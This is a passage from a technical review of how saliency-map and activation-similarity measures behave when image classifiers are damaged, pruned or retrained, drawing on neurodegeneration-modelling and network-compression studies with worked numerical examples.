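where μ is the mean of the window, σ² its variance, and σ_AB the covariance, which is high when the two windows are bright in the same places. C₁ and C₂ are small constants. Suppose both windows have the same mean and a variance of 0.04, and C₂ is 0.001. If the covariance is also 0.04, SSIM is 1. If the covariance is 0, SSIM falls to 0.001/0.081, or about 0.01.

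Damage to the network and noise in the maps can both produce a low SSIM. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) proved that, for given window means and a covariance that is not negative, the expected size of SSIM is smallest when the covariance is zero. Pure noise meets that condition, and rescaling the maps does not remove this effect. A method with speckled maps, such as the plain gradient, will therefore seem more sensitive to damage than a method with smooth maps, even if it carries no more information about the network. One way to allow for this is to measure how much the intact network's map changes between two slightly noisy copies of the image, and to treat only a clearly larger change as a sign of damage.

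The third common measure looks only at the brightest part of each map. Khalid, Saleem and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Impact of Model Pruning on Long-Tail Forgetting and Explanation Reliability*, take the 20% of pixels with the highest values in each map and compute the intersection over union, or IoU:

Stability IoU = |S_intact ∩ S_damaged| / |S_intact ∪ S_damaged|

where each S is one map's set of top pixels. In a map of 100 pixels, each set has 20. If the sets share 10 pixels, together they cover 30, so the IoU is 10/30 = 0.33. This sounds low for maps that agree on half of their brightest pixels. Two random sets of 20 would share about 4 pixels and cover 36, which gives 4/36 = 0.11.

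An IoU of 0.11 therefore means no agreement beyond chance, as does a value of zero for rank correlation or SSIM. When Adebayo and colleagues compared the gradient maps of 50 photographs with random maps, the average rank correlation and the average SSIM were both within 0.001 of zero. These baselines may be too low, which would overstate how closely a damaged network's maps resemble the intact network's. Photographers tend to put the subject in the middle, so maps of two different photographs may overlap more than random maps do. Comparing the intact network's maps of unrelated images would give a more realistic baseline.

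None of these measures reliably shows that a map has become weaker. If damage halves every attribution, the order of the pixels stays the same, so rank correlation and IoU are both still 1. SSIM does fall when computed on the raw maps. Ignoring its small constants, each of its two factors drops to 0.8, which gives 0.64. But most researchers rescale their maps first, which brings SSIM back to 1. Adebayo and colleagues argue that what rescaling discards does not affect how people perceive the picture. Even if that is true, someone looking for damage should record each map's total and peak before rescaling.

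IoU also has a problem with blank maps. The calculation always selects 20% of the pixels, even if a damaged network's Grad-CAM map is zero everywhere. All the pixels in that map are tied, so the IoU depends on how the software breaks ties.

### Agreement with where a person would look

Often there is no intact network to compare with, but someone has marked the object or the disease in the image, so the map can be compared with the marked region instead. The simplest test is the pointing game, in which a map scores a hit if its brightest point lies inside that region. A method's score is the share of its maps that hit. *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2016) used this test to compare methods.

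Only the brightest point counts, so a map can score a hit with most of its attribution outside the target. Small targets are also hard to hit, because the brightest point of an enlarged map always lies at the centre of one of the original grid cells. In *SVD-Fusion CAM*, Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues (2026) tested a brain tumour classifier whose last layer has 8 by 8 cells. Pituitary tumours covered 0.9 of a cell on average, and Grad-CAM hit 1.3% of them. It hit 47% of meningiomas, which covered about three cells. If a small tumour lies between cell centres, no weighting of the feature maps can produce a hit. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues estimate that a target needs to cover about four cells before the result depends more on the map than on the target's position in the grid.

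IoU can also compare a map with a marked region, once a threshold has turned the map into a set of pixels. When the object is large, IoU tends to favour diffuse maps. Suppose an object fills 44 of 100 pixels. A compact map of 20 pixels, all on the object, has an IoU of 20/44 = 0.45. A map of 60 pixels that covers the whole object and 16 pixels of background has an IoU of 44/60 = 0.73. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues saw this in everyday photographs where objects filled 44% of the image on average. Their compact maps had a lower IoU than those of most other methods, but had the highest IoU for objects smaller than a tenth of the image.

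Another option needs no threshold. It is the measure of concentration on the chest that Chapagai and colleagues used, which they call anatomical enrichment:

E = (attribution inside the region / total attribution) / (area of the region / area of the image)

If the chest fills 60% of an X-ray and contains 90% of the attribution, E is 0.9/0.6 = 1.5. Dividing by the region's size matters when comparing hospitals, because some frame the chest more tightly than others. However, the highest possible E still depends on the framing. It is 1.67 if the chest fills 60% of the image and 1.25 if it fills 80%.

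Chapagai and colleagues also assign a value of 1 to maps that are zero everywhere, so a network that produces only such maps scores the same as one whose maps are uniform. They deliberately chose a large region that covers the lungs and heart plus a margin, so a map that highlights the wrong lung can get the highest possible score. At Stanford, the region contained 99% of the pixels that radiologists had marked as disease.

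The more basic difficulty is that a person marks where the object is, but the network may use evidence from elsewhere in the image. In *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026) imagine a set of X-rays in which every picture with a tumour also has a small cross at the bottom. A network trained on them would learn to detect the cross. A map that highlights the cross would be correct, but it would fail every test in this section that relies on a marked tumour.

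Something similar may have happened with the brain tumours. Gliomas and meningiomas covered about the same number of grid cells, but the maps of Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues were far less concentrated on gliomas (1.73, against 4.20 for meningiomas, on the same scale as enrichment). Gliomas have blurred edges and swelling around them, and the network may have used the swelling, which lies outside the marked area. The study did not test this explanation. A low localisation score alone therefore cannot distinguish a poor map of a sound network from a good map of a network that uses the background.

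### Effect on the output

If a network relies on the highlighted pixels, removing them should change its prediction. *RISE* (2018) turned this idea into two widely used tests. The deletion test removes pixels in order, starting with the brightest in the map, and plots the probability of the class. A small area under the curve means that the probability fell quickly, which suggests a faithful map. The insertion test starts from an empty or blurred image and restores the pixels in the same order, so a large area under its curve suggests a faithful map.

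Khalid and colleagues use a related measure, the area over the perturbation curve, or AOPC:

AOPC = (1/T) Σₜ (p₀ − pₜ)/p₀

where p₀ is the original probability, pₜ is the probability after masking step t, and T is the number of steps, 20 in their study. With only two steps, a fall from 0.8 to 0.4 and then to 0.2 gives relative losses of 0.5 and 0.75, and an AOPC of 0.625.

Dividing by p₀ matters when one of the networks is damaged. If damage lowers the original probability from 0.9 to 0.2, the deletion curve starts at 0.2 and the area under it is usually small, so the map seems faithful because the network is unsure. AOPC avoids this problem but becomes unstable when p₀ is close to zero, so Khalid and colleagues leave out images with a probability below 0.01. In a badly damaged network, those may be the images on which it failed. A high AOPC also does not mean that the network is right, since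 a map can faithfully show the evidence for a wrong answer.

Like occlusion, all these tests feed the network images unlike any it saw in training. Researchers disagree about which test suffers more from this. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) favors deletion because the first steps of deletion stay close to the real image, whereas insertion starts from a black one. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues give deletion less weight for brain scans because fine texture matters for diagnosis and replacing tissue creates a very unnatural image.

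A random control, which removes pixels in an arbitrary order, shows how much of the effect comes from masking itself. The ROAD score has a different control built in. At each of several fractions k, it compares the probability after removing the least highlighted pixels with the probability after removing the most highlighted ones, and averages the differences:

ROAD = average over k of [p(least highlighted removed) − p(most highlighted removed)]

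ROAD replaces removed pixels with a noisy blend of the surrounding ones, which leaves fewer artificial edges than black patches would. But like deletion and insertion, it uses only the map's ranking of the pixels, so none of the three detects a uniform loss of strength in the map.

Some measures give good scores to maps that contain no information. Average drop multiplies the image by the map, so that only the highlighted parts stay bright, and records how much confidence the network loses. A map with the value 1 everywhere leaves the image unchanged, so it gets a perfect score. Domeniconi and colleagues also tried a map with the value 0.5 at all but two pixels, and its average drop was about as good as that of real methods.

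They then checked the measures on artificial pictures of coloured shapes on crowded backgrounds. The backgrounds were unrelated to the labels, so the correct map should mark only the shape. Average drop agreed least with this known answer, and ROAD did considerably better. The answer is an approximation, because a network could recognise a triangle from a single corner.

### When the sharper map is less faithful

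People tend to trust a map more if it marks a small, well-defined area. Ahmed and Syfullah (2026), in *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data*, found the opposite in a network that recognises hand signs. They compared Grad-CAM with Grad-CAM++, a variant that weights each position separately. The Grad-CAM++ maps closely followed the fingers, while the Grad-CAM maps covered the whole hand and a little beyond. On 200 test images, the broader maps did better on every measure:

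| Map | Deletion area (lower is better) | Insertion area (higher is better) | Average drop (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.211 | 0.605 | – |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.110 | 0.774 | 97.4% |
| Grad-CAM | 0.081 | 0.888 | 53.7% |

Ahmed and Syfullah conclude that the network gathers evidence from the whole hand. The deletion result is the most convincing, because *Making Sense of Dependence* reports that deletion usually favours sharper maps and insertion favours spread-out ones. Average drop is weaker evidence, since it favours any map that leaves more of the image visible.

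The same two researchers also worked on *AgroVisNet* (Mandal, Ahmed and Syfullah, 2026), a study of plant diseases with a less clear result. The compact Grad-CAM++ maps again had the larger average drop, 61.6% against 41.5%. On insertion, both methods were only slightly better than random order (0.932 and 0.925 against 0.902), and on deletion both were worse than random (0.356 and 0.340 against 0.225). Mandal and colleagues explain that the leaf fills most of the picture, so the network can still recognise the disease after losing a compact patch. This is plausible, but it leaves average drop as the main evidence against the sharper map.

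Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues drew the opposite conclusion from a similar conflict. Combining two layers made their maps of brain tumours more precise, and the share of hits in the pointing game rose from 26% to 43%. The deletion area got worse, from 0.453 to 0.510, while the insertion area barely changed. They blame the deletion test, arguing that it removes scattered pixels when a map is detailed, which disturbs the image less than removing one solid patch. The more detailed maps had no such disadvantage on everyday photographs. That fits their explanation but does not rule out that the brain-scan maps were less faithful.

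### Comparing activations without a map

A representational dissimilarity matrix detects changes inside a network without any heatmap. Neuroscientists use such matrices to compare brain recordings with each other and with computer models. The investigator shows the network a fixed set of images and records the activations of one layer for each of them. Every pair of images i and j then gets a dissimilarity

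Dᵢⱼ = 1 − r(aᵢ, aⱼ)

where aᵢ is the list of activations for image i and r is the ordinary correlation between two lists. Images that the layer treats alike have a dissimilarity near 0. The values form a square table with zeros on the diagonal, and 100 images give 4,950 different pairs.

To compare two networks, the investigator computes the rank correlation between their tables. Suppose that in the intact network the dissimilarity is 0.2 for a boxer and a cat, 0.8 for the cat and a car, and 0.9 for the boxer and the car. If damage changes these values to 0.7, 0.4 and 0.3, the order reverses and the correlation is −1. In the damaged layer, the boxer is closer to the car than to the cat. If the values instead shrink to 0.1, 0.4 and 0.45, the correlation is still 1, although the layer separates the car from the animals less clearly, so the raw values are worth checking too, as they are for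 saliency maps.

The two layers do not need the same number of units, because the comparison uses only relations between images. It can therefore compare a network with a much smaller version of itself, or with one that learned similar features in different units. Each of 100 images appears in 99 pairs, so the pairs are not independent and a standard significance test would exaggerate the evidence. A better test shuffles the order of the images in one table many times and checks how often the resulting correlation is at least as high as the original.

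The matrix also misses some kinds of damage. If a fault swaps the outputs of two units, every dissimilarity stays the same, but the next layer receives the wrong values and the network may fail. Damage to later layers does not affect the matrix. Since the matrix describes relations between whole images, it cannot show which part of an image the network relied on.

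## Cutting connections and units at random

Most experiments that cut a vision network's connections at random come from researchers who study dementia and brain injury. They train an image classifier, damage it step by step, and compare its mistakes with those of patients. These experiments are also good for testing saliency maps, because the researchers know how much they cut and can run the intact network on the same images. But only a few used saliency maps, and most of the later experiments compared activations instead.

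### Wrong answers as the damage grows

In *Modeling cognitive deficits following neurodegenerative diseases and traumatic brain injuries*, Lusch, Weholt and colleagues (2016) wanted to imitate the swellings on nerve fibres that occur after head injuries and in diseases such as Alzheimer's. The worst swellings block all signals. To represent a complete block, the researchers set randomly chosen weights to zero and left the biases unchanged. They damaged three networks. One reads handwritten digits, another sorts photographs into 1,000 classes, and a third decides whether two photographs show the same person.

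The intact digit network assigned a probability of 0.999987 to the correct label for a handwritten 2. It became noticeably less confident at about 12% damage and made its first mistake at 30%, when it classified the digit as a 1. Beyond 90% damage, all ten digits had similar probabilities.

The photograph network first mislabelled a green pepper at 12% damage. Some of its wrong answers, such as "granny smith" and "tennis ball", have a similar colour or shape, but later ones, such as "hair slide", make less sense. On a harder picture of mixed vegetables, errors began at 4% and ranged from "cucumber" to "teddy bear". Lusch and colleagues cut a different random set of weights from the intact network at each level, so when the network sometimes answered "bell pepper" again at a higher level of damage, it had not recovered.

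The face network converts each photograph into a list of numbers and matches two photographs as the same person if their lists are close enough. As the damage grew, the distances between all the lists shrank. The network wrongly matched George W. Bush with his father, then with Bill Clinton, and eventually matched every pair of pictures. A stricter threshold would not have helped, because the two pictures of the younger Bush did not stay closer to each other than to pictures of other people.

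The percentage of damage alone does not predict how much accuracy a network loses. In the curves that Lusch and colleagues fitted to their results, accuracy had fallen halfway to chance at roughly 14% damage for the photographs, 39% for the digits and 58% for the faces. Even within one network, the result depended heavily on which weights were cut. Cutting the largest first was about the worst case, and cutting the smallest first was about the best. Researchers who test only one random selection at each level of damage can therefore mistake luck for an effect of the damage.

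With every weight at zero, the digit network labelled all images "1". Only the biases remained, so the answer no longer depended on the image. A gradient map of this network would be blank, although the network would still label every actual 1 correctly. Partly damaged networks also tended to give certain answers, 0, 4 and 9 at 20% damage and mainly 1 and 6 at 40%. A correct answer from a badly damaged network is therefore weak evidence that it recognised anything.

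### When the heatmap spreads out

A 2021 workshop paper, *In Silico Modelling of Neurodegeneration Using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, added saliency maps to this kind of experiment. The researchers damaged object classifiers either by deleting random weights, to imitate the loss of synapses (the connections between nerve cells), or by removing whole units or filters, to imitate the death of the cells themselves. After each step, they measured accuracy and used SSIM to compare the damaged network's maps with those of the intact network.

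Accuracy fell with both kinds of damage, but more when the researchers deleted weights. The abstract gives no reason for the difference, but the structure of a filter suggests one. A 3 by 3 filter that reads a colour image has 27 weights. If each weight has a 20% chance of deletion, the filter keeps all 27 with a probability of 0.8²⁷, or about 0.2%. Deleting weights at random therefore distorts nearly every filter in the first layer, whereas removing 20% of the filters leaves the others unchanged.

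As the damage increased, the maps became more dispersed and moved away from the main object, and SSIM fell. The abstract describes this as a "shift in attention". It doesn't give the SSIM values or name the saliency method, so readers can't tell from it how large the effect was or how noisy the maps were before the damage.

Members of the same group published a fuller study in 2022 using VGG19, a network with 16 convolutional layers. Moore, Wilms and colleagues later acknowledged, in *Simulation of neuroplasticity in a CNN-based in-silico model of neurodegeneration* (2023), that injuring only 15–20% of synapses in the earlier experiments, including this one, caused an extreme loss of recognition. Beyond that point, many of the maps come from networks that barely recognise anything, so it is hard to say what a change in attention would mean.

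A map can disperse because the network now relies on the background, or because almost no evidence for the class is left anywhere. Consider a class activation map with four positions, no bias, and the object in the top left:

| Network | Raw map | Class score | Map rescaled to 0–1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | [19, 1; 1, 1] | 5.5 | [1, 0; 0, 0] |
| Relies on the background | [1, 10; 2, 9] | 5.5 | [0, 1; 0.11, 0.89] |
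| Has almost no evidence left | [0.01, 0.10; 0.02, 0.09] | 0.055 | [0, 1; 0.11, 0.89] |

The two damaged networks have the same rescaled map, so SSIM computed on rescaled maps cannot distinguish them, even though the evidence has moved in one network and nearly disappeared in the other. The class score and the total of the raw map do distinguish them. Covering the background would too, because it would sharply lower the score of the network that relies on it and barely change the other's.

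A high score for the correct class also does not show that the network favors that class, because damage can raise the scores of all classes together. The nearly equal probabilities that Lusch and colleagues saw beyond 90% damage could come from ten scores near 0 or ten scores near 5. In the second case, the map for the correct class might still be bright even though its score is hardly higher than the others. Subtracting the strongest rival's class activation map from the correct class's map can reveal this. Biases aside, the values in the difference map add up to a total proportional to the difference between the two scores, so the map shows which parts of the image still favor one class over the other.

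The two maps also have to be for the same class. If the software draws a map for whichever class the network predicts, it may draw one for "bell pepper" with the intact network and one for "hair slide" with the damaged network.

Noise alone can also lower SSIM. If cutting weights makes the gradients more erratic, SSIM will fall and the map will look dispersed, even if the network still depends on the object. Averaging the maps over noisy copies of the image would help identify this case, because erratic gradients should partly cancel out while real reliance on the background should remain.

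A network may be damaged even if its map looks unchanged. Adebayo and colleagues warn that looking at maps is not enough to distinguish networks with the same structure but very different weights.

The word "attention" also suggests more than a network like VGG19 can do, since it applies the same filters at every position and has no separate mechanism for choosing where to look. People with hemispatial neglect, a common result of a stroke, fail to notice things on one side, and a behavioural test can reveal this. In *Toward personalized neurorehabilitation*, Defferrard, Zeugin and colleagues test a network's behaviour directly. Their network has sharp vision only at the centre of its gaze. They switch off units in different layers and assess the resulting deficits on a visual attention task, so they don't have to infer attention from a heatmap.

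### What survives in the activations

A network can lose evidence in its class score without losing information internally. In *Modeling Neurodegeneration in silico With Deep Learning*, Tuladhar, Moore and colleagues (2021) looked for surviving information by comparing activations. They trained 25 copies of VGG19 on small photographs from 100 classes, grouped into 20 broader categories such as flowers and insects. The copies differed in the random starting weights of their last layers and reached an average accuracy of 76.5%. The researchers then cut random connections in steps of 0.1%, without restoring any.

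Accuracy was already measurably lower with 0.2% of the connections cut, and by 30% it had fallen to chance, which is 1% for 100 classes. Tuladhar and colleagues also computed representational dissimilarity matrices from the last layer before the output. The activations for different images became more alike as more connections were cut, but even at 30%, the pattern of similarities between images correlated with the pattern in the intact network.

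They measured this correlation with Kendall's τ, which takes every possible pair of entries in one matrix and checks whether the other matrix puts them in the same order:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Without ties, a τ of 0 means that the matrices agree on half of these comparisons and a τ of 0.5 means that they agree on 75%. Like Spearman's correlation, τ does not change when strength falls uniformly.

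The comparison with random noise is also a weak test. Tuladhar and colleagues obtained their noise level by scrambling the intact network's matrix, which gives a τ of almost exactly zero. But even an untrained network can produce similar activations for two pictures of blue sky, because their pixels are similar. An untrained network with random weights would therefore be a stricter control. If the damaged networks matched the intact ones better than untrained networks did, some of what they had learned must have survived.

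The broad categories survived more damage than the differences between individual classes. Different kinds of flowers, for example, had similar activations, even though training did not specify which classes belong together. In the intact networks, 39% of wrong answers were in the right category, against 5% by chance. This share stayed the same until 1.3% of the connections had been removed, after which the errors became more random.

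A saliency map for "rose" could easily miss this kind of partial failure. If the damaged network can still identify the picture as a flower, but not which kind, the scores for "rose" and "tulip" may both depend on the petals. Both maps would then highlight the right place, and the failure would appear in the small difference between the scores. Adding up the maps for all flowers and comparing the sum with the maps for other categories might show that the network still recognises the broad category.

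Other measures estimate how much usable information the activations contain. *Separability and geometry of object manifolds in deep neural networks* treats the activations from different pictures of one object as a cloud of points and calculates classification capacity, the amount of information about categories that could be read out per unit. Capacity increases from layer to layer in trained networks, but only slightly in networks with random weights. In a damaged network, this measure could show whether the categories have become mixed up or are still separable but the output layer fails to separate them. It would not show where in the image the information came from.

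### Recovery after retraining

Brains can partly compensate for damage by strengthening or rearranging the connections that remain. To imitate this, Moore and colleagues retrained a version of VGG19 after each round of cuts. The network sorted small photographs into ten classes. In each round, they cut a random fifth of the remaining weights and then retrained the others by going through all 50,000 training images three times. The cut weights stayed at zero. After n rounds, the fraction of missing weights is

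1 − (1 − 0.2)ⁿ

which gives 20% after one round, 48.8% after three and 96.5% after fifteen. They repeated the whole procedure ten times, and the first round had these results:

| Measure | Intact | After cutting 20% | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 93.7% | 10.0% | 92.4% |
| Agreement with the intact network's dissimilarities (τ) | 1 | 0.25 | 0.78 |
| Brain-Score | 0.342 | 0.335 | 0.341 |

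An accuracy of 10% is no better than giving every picture the same label. The pattern of similarities was also badly disturbed, since a τ of 0.25 means the two matrices agreed on only about 63% of comparisons. After retraining, they agreed on 89%. Accuracy collapsed after each further cut and recovered each time, though less completely towards the end. With 96.5% of the weights gone, retraining still restored it to 77.6%.

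Such a quick recovery suggests that the first cut did not destroy most of what the network had learned. The collapse may be partly due to batch normalisation, which this network uses to rescale activations with averages collected during training. Cutting a fifth of the weights changes the activations, so the old averages no longer fit, and retraining updates them. Moore and colleagues did not separate this effect from relearning by the surviving weights. A simple control would be to update only the averages and keep the surviving weights fixed.

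VGG19 is also much larger than the task requires, so it might have recovered by drawing on spare weights. Moore and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with a compressed version that had 8.5% of the original weights but was almost as accurate. After losing 48.8% of its remaining weights, this version still recovered to 89.6% accuracy. When both networks were cut to about 0.7 million weights, the compressed one did better after retraining (88.1% against 77.6%). This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size, because the large network had lost 96.5% of its weights at random, while the compressed one had lost most of its weights through careful selection. Once the compressed network had lost 83% or more of its remaining weights, its results varied by about 20 percentage points between runs, perhaps because some cuts severed a connection that it could not replace.

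The Brain-Score in the table measures how well a network's activations predict recordings from the visual areas of macaque monkeys. Moore and colleagues present its recovery as a sign that retrained networks keep brain-like features. But in the large network the score had hardly fallen, from 0.342 when the network was intact to 0.335 when it could not recognise anything, a difference well within the reported spread. In the compressed network the same cut lowered it more clearly, from 0.343 to 0.291. A network can therefore have a high Brain-Score and still fail completely at the task, so the score gives little indication of whether a particular network is working.

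Weights can also shrink gradually instead of disappearing at once. *Simulating progressive neurodegeneration in silico with deep artificial neural networks* found that gradual decay delayed the loss of function, especially when only some of the weights decayed. This is partly because shrinking the weights can preserve the pattern of a layer's outputs, while cutting half of them at random changes it. In a layer with ReLU and no biases, halving every weight halves every output, so later layers receive the same pattern in a weaker form.

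*Degradation and plasticity in convolutional neural networks*, a 2023 workshop paper, combined gradual decay with retraining on only part of the original images. Even after severe decay, retraining made the activations similar to the healthy network's again. The paper compared them layer by layer using centred kernel alignment, which, like the dissimilarity matrices, tests whether images that produce similar activations in one layer also do so in the other. Early layers stayed close to the original throughout, while later layers were much more likely to drift. Grad-CAM usually takes its feature maps from the last convolutional layer, so its maps might look different after retraining even where the network's answers are correct again.

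All these experiments spread the damage over the whole network, whereas a disease may affect some brain areas more than others. Shah, Tran and Yamins (2024) criticise this in *Modeling Localized Synaptic Degeneration and Neural Plasticity in Visual Cortex*. They damaged one block at a time in a network whose four blocks stand for successive visual areas (V1, V2, V4 and IT). Without retraining, damage to V4 or IT harmed face matching most, while recognising digits by colour contrast depended more on V1, V2 and V4 than on IT.

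Shah and colleagues measured performance on these tasks by training a new linear layer on the damaged network's activations. Their accuracy figures therefore show how much task information can still be read from the activations, not how well the original output layer would perform. This method may make a network seem less impaired than it would to someone using it after the damage without retraining.

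With retraining, the network regained much of its ability to classify photographs even after losing about 99.85% of the connections in one block. It needed about 1/128 of the training images to recover from damage to V1 or V2, and about 1/32 for V4 or IT. But the damaged V1 block never regained its ability to predict recordings from the real V1. Once the V1 block had lost about 99% of its connections, the V2 block predicted those recordings better. Synthetic images made to activate V2 filters also changed from complex textures to simpler, edge-like patterns, which suggests that V2 had taken over some of V1's function.

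The retrained network can thus reach similar answers through different internal computations, and it may also use different parts of the image. Neither Moore and colleagues nor Shah and colleagues tested this with saliency maps. A useful experiment would compare maps from the intact and retrained networks for images that both label correctly. Retraining can also change the maps of an undamaged network, so the experiment would need an intact copy given the same extra training to show how much of the change is due to the damage.

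### How far the likeness to patients goes

Much of this research aims to model posterior cortical atrophy, a form of Alzheimer's disease that mainly affects the visual areas of the brain. Patients gradually lose the ability to recognise what they see. Doctors can test this by asking them to name line drawings of objects, a task similar to image classification. In a University of Calgary article, Nils Forkert, who led the study with 25 networks, argues that a single well-established model can replace some research on patients. Researchers can damage the model in many ways, and would otherwise have to scan hundreds of people to get similar information.

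Tuladhar and colleagues also point out that patients and damaged networks make similar mistakes. A patient may mistake a fork for a knife, much as a slightly damaged network mistakes a rose for another flower. People with semantic dementia, who gradually lose their knowledge of what things are, forget details of particular objects before they forget the broad category. The damaged networks lost this information in the same order.

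This resemblance may have a simpler explanation. Similar classes tend to have similar scores, so a small disturbance is most likely to raise a similar class's score above that of the correct one. That would happen in almost any good classifier, whether or not it works like a brain. Damage also made the networks' errors more frequent without making them more plausible or more like those of patients. The share of near misses was the same as in the intact networks up to 1.3% damage, then fell.

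The amount of damage is harder to reconcile with the disease. The networks were impaired after losing 0.2% of their connections, while people usually develop symptoms only after losing much more tissue. Tuladhar and colleagues note that doctors often recognise the disease late, which may exaggerate the difference. They also cite patients whose cortex was 10–20% thinner in the affected regions, and others whose performance on visual tasks was 40–50% lower. They consider these changes comparable to those in their networks after 10–20% damage, but call for a more rigorous comparison. Cortical thickness and the percentage of missing weights are different quantities, so similar numbers could be a coincidence.

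Retraining makes the decline smoother, which Moore and colleagues regard as more realistic. But patients don't relearn from 50,000 correctly labelled pictures after each stage of a disease. The smaller training sets that Shah and colleagues tried are closer to a patient's experience, though their network still needed thousands of pictures.

Convolutional networks also differ from brains in that a filter uses the same weights everywhere in the image, so cutting one weight changes the response at every position. Damage to a small part of a person's visual cortex can impair vision in just one part of the visual field, but randomly cutting a shared filter weight cannot produce such a local gap. A map that spreads over the whole image may therefore partly reflect weight sharing.

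Cutting connections completely may not imitate nerve injury well. Lusch and colleagues also tried a mixture based on measurements of injured nerves in rats, in which some weights fell to zero, others were halved or distorted, and a few stayed the same. Accuracy declined more gradually than when all the affected weights fell to zero. *Built to Last* (2018) compared complete removal with such partial injuries in a model of the moth's sense of smell. The effect of one kind of injury predicted the effect of the other for a large group of cells whose signals the next layer pools, but not for a smaller group.

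Researchers can still use damaged networks to test saliency maps, since that requires only known damage and an intact copy of the network. But a claim that the maps show what happens to a patient's attention would need evidence from patients. Moore and colleagues proposed checking their model against naming tests and repeated brain scans of people with Alzheimer's disease, but left this for later work.

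## Pruning and other compression

Moore and colleagues' network did no better than guessing after losing a random fifth of its weights. Engineers often remove far more to run a network on a phone or a medical device, but they choose the weights carefully and usually retrain the rest. According to *Dissecting Pruned Neural Networks* (2019), the widely used classifier ResNet-50 kept its full accuracy with 16.8% of its weights and lost about one percentage point with 10%.

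Compression is a mild impairment that investigators can increase in small steps while keeping the original network for comparison. But average accuracy can hide the harm compression does. In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) found that compressed networks with similar overall accuracy behaved very differently on a small subset of images.

### Choosing which weights to remove

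Khalid and colleagues compared four pruning rules. The simplest removes the weights closest to zero, on the assumption that small weights contribute least. Random pruning removes weights regardless of their values and serves as a lower bound.

SNIP estimates how much the training error L would change without a given weight θ:

SNIP score = |θ × ∂L/∂θ|

SNIP scores each weight by the absolute value of the weight times its error gradient, then removes the weights with the lowest scores. Suppose one weight is 0.5 with a gradient of 0.01, and another is 0.1 with a gradient of 0.2. Smallest-weight pruning would remove the second, but SNIP removes the first because its score is 0.005, compared with 0.02 for the second.

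GraSP aims to keep the network trainable. Its score for weight i is

GraSP score = −θᵢ × (Hg)ᵢ

where g lists the error gradients of all the weights and H contains the second derivatives, which describe how those gradients change when the weights change. The score estimates how removing the weight would affect the overall size of the gradients. Training needs those gradients to improve the network, so GraSP keeps the weights whose removal would shrink them most.

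Both rules use gradients of the training error with respect to the weights. Grad-CAM uses gradients of the class score with respect to activations, so neither rule directly preserves the maps.

### Rare diseases and their maps

Khalid and colleagues tested the rules on chest X-rays with 20 labels and on photographs of eight kinds of skin lesion. Both datasets have very uneven class sizes. The X-ray training set has 44,625 images labelled "no finding" and only 88 with pneumomediastinum (air in the space between the lungs). They pruned ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121, removing between 0 and 95% of the weights in steps of 5%. With three repetitions, this made 960 configurations.

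Smallest-weight pruning did little harm to performance at first, then caused a sudden collapse at high sparsity (the share of weights removed). SNIP led to the most gradual decline. GraSP lowered performance immediately but did less further harm. Random pruning ruined the networks at low sparsity.

Under all four rules, performance generally fell earlier and further on rare classes than on common ones. Holste, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *How Does Pruning Impact Long-Tailed Multi-Label Medical Image Classifiers?*, had already found this for smallest-weight pruning, using 30 networks for each of two X-ray sets. Average performance did not drop significantly until they had removed 60–65% of the weights. But performance on rarer diseases tended to fall by a fifth at a lower sparsity (rank correlations of 0.61 and 0.93 between disease frequency and that sparsity). The X-rays on which the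 pruned and original networks disagreed most were 3.2 times as likely as others to show four or more diseases.

Khalid and colleagues suggest that a network learns several overlapping ways to recognise a common disease but few for a rare one, so pruning is more likely to remove something essential for recognising the rare disease. They did not test this directly. *Pruning has a disparate impact on model accuracy* (2022) attributes differences in how pruning affects each group's accuracy to the size of the group's error gradients and the curvature of its error.

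Khalid and colleagues found that the stability of Grad-CAM maps (their overlap with the original network's maps) and their faithfulness both depended mainly on the pruning rule. With smallest-weight pruning, the maps stayed almost identical at low sparsity, then collapsed along with performance. The maps changed gradually under SNIP, while under GraSP they changed immediately and then remained fairly stable. Faithfulness held up under both of these rules even as performance declined, but random pruning soon brought it close to zero.

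The maps for common and rare diseases did not differ consistently. This evidence is weaker than the evidence on performance, because the map measurements used only 500 images per set, sampled in the original class proportions. The rarest label in the X-ray test set appears in 55 of 21,081 images, so a sample of 500 would contain only one or two examples, and noise could easily hide a moderate effect of rarity.

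A larger problem with the comparison between rules is that Khalid and colleagues applied them at different times. They applied SNIP and GraSP before training the networks on the medical images, so the remaining weights could adapt. They applied smallest-weight and random pruning after training and did not retrain the networks. SNIP's advantage at high sparsity may therefore come from the training that followed pruning rather than from how it chooses weights.

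Another experiment suggests that training matters a great deal. In *Attribution Preservation in Network Compression for Reliable Network Interpretation*, Park, Yang and colleagues (2020) repeatedly removed the smallest weights from the VGG16 network, retraining it each time. With 97% of the weights gone, the brightest point of the Grad-CAM map still lay on the object 75% of the time, compared with 80% for the original network. They used everyday photographs and counted only correct predictions, so these numbers are not directly comparable with earlier results. But they show that pruning the smallest weights does not have to destroy the maps.

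Whether pruning comes before or after training also affects how stable the maps are at low sparsity. Removing a few of the smallest weights from a trained network leaves it nearly the same, so its maps should barely change. SNIP prunes before training, so a SNIP network's maps may differ from the original's just because the two networks were trained separately. Training a second unpruned network would show how much difference to expect without pruning.

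### When the gradient disappears

To find out why the maps failed, Khalid and colleagues examined the two quantities that Grad-CAM combines. They counted a gradient as near zero if it was below 0.0001, and an activation if it was below 0.01. These are the shares near zero for the chest X-rays, with 95% of the weights removed from the pruned networks:

| Pruning rule | ResNet-50 gradients | ResNet-50 activations | DenseNet-121 gradients | DenseNet-121 activations |
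|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.2% | 58.4% | 65.5% | 14.9% |
| SNIP | 30.0% | 48.7% | 76.2% | 51.1% |
| GraSP | 76.3% | 55.7% | 93.3% | 41.7% |
| Smallest weights | 100.0% | 3.4% | 99.7% | 27.8% |
| Random | 96.5% | 32.1% | 97.9% | 67.2% |

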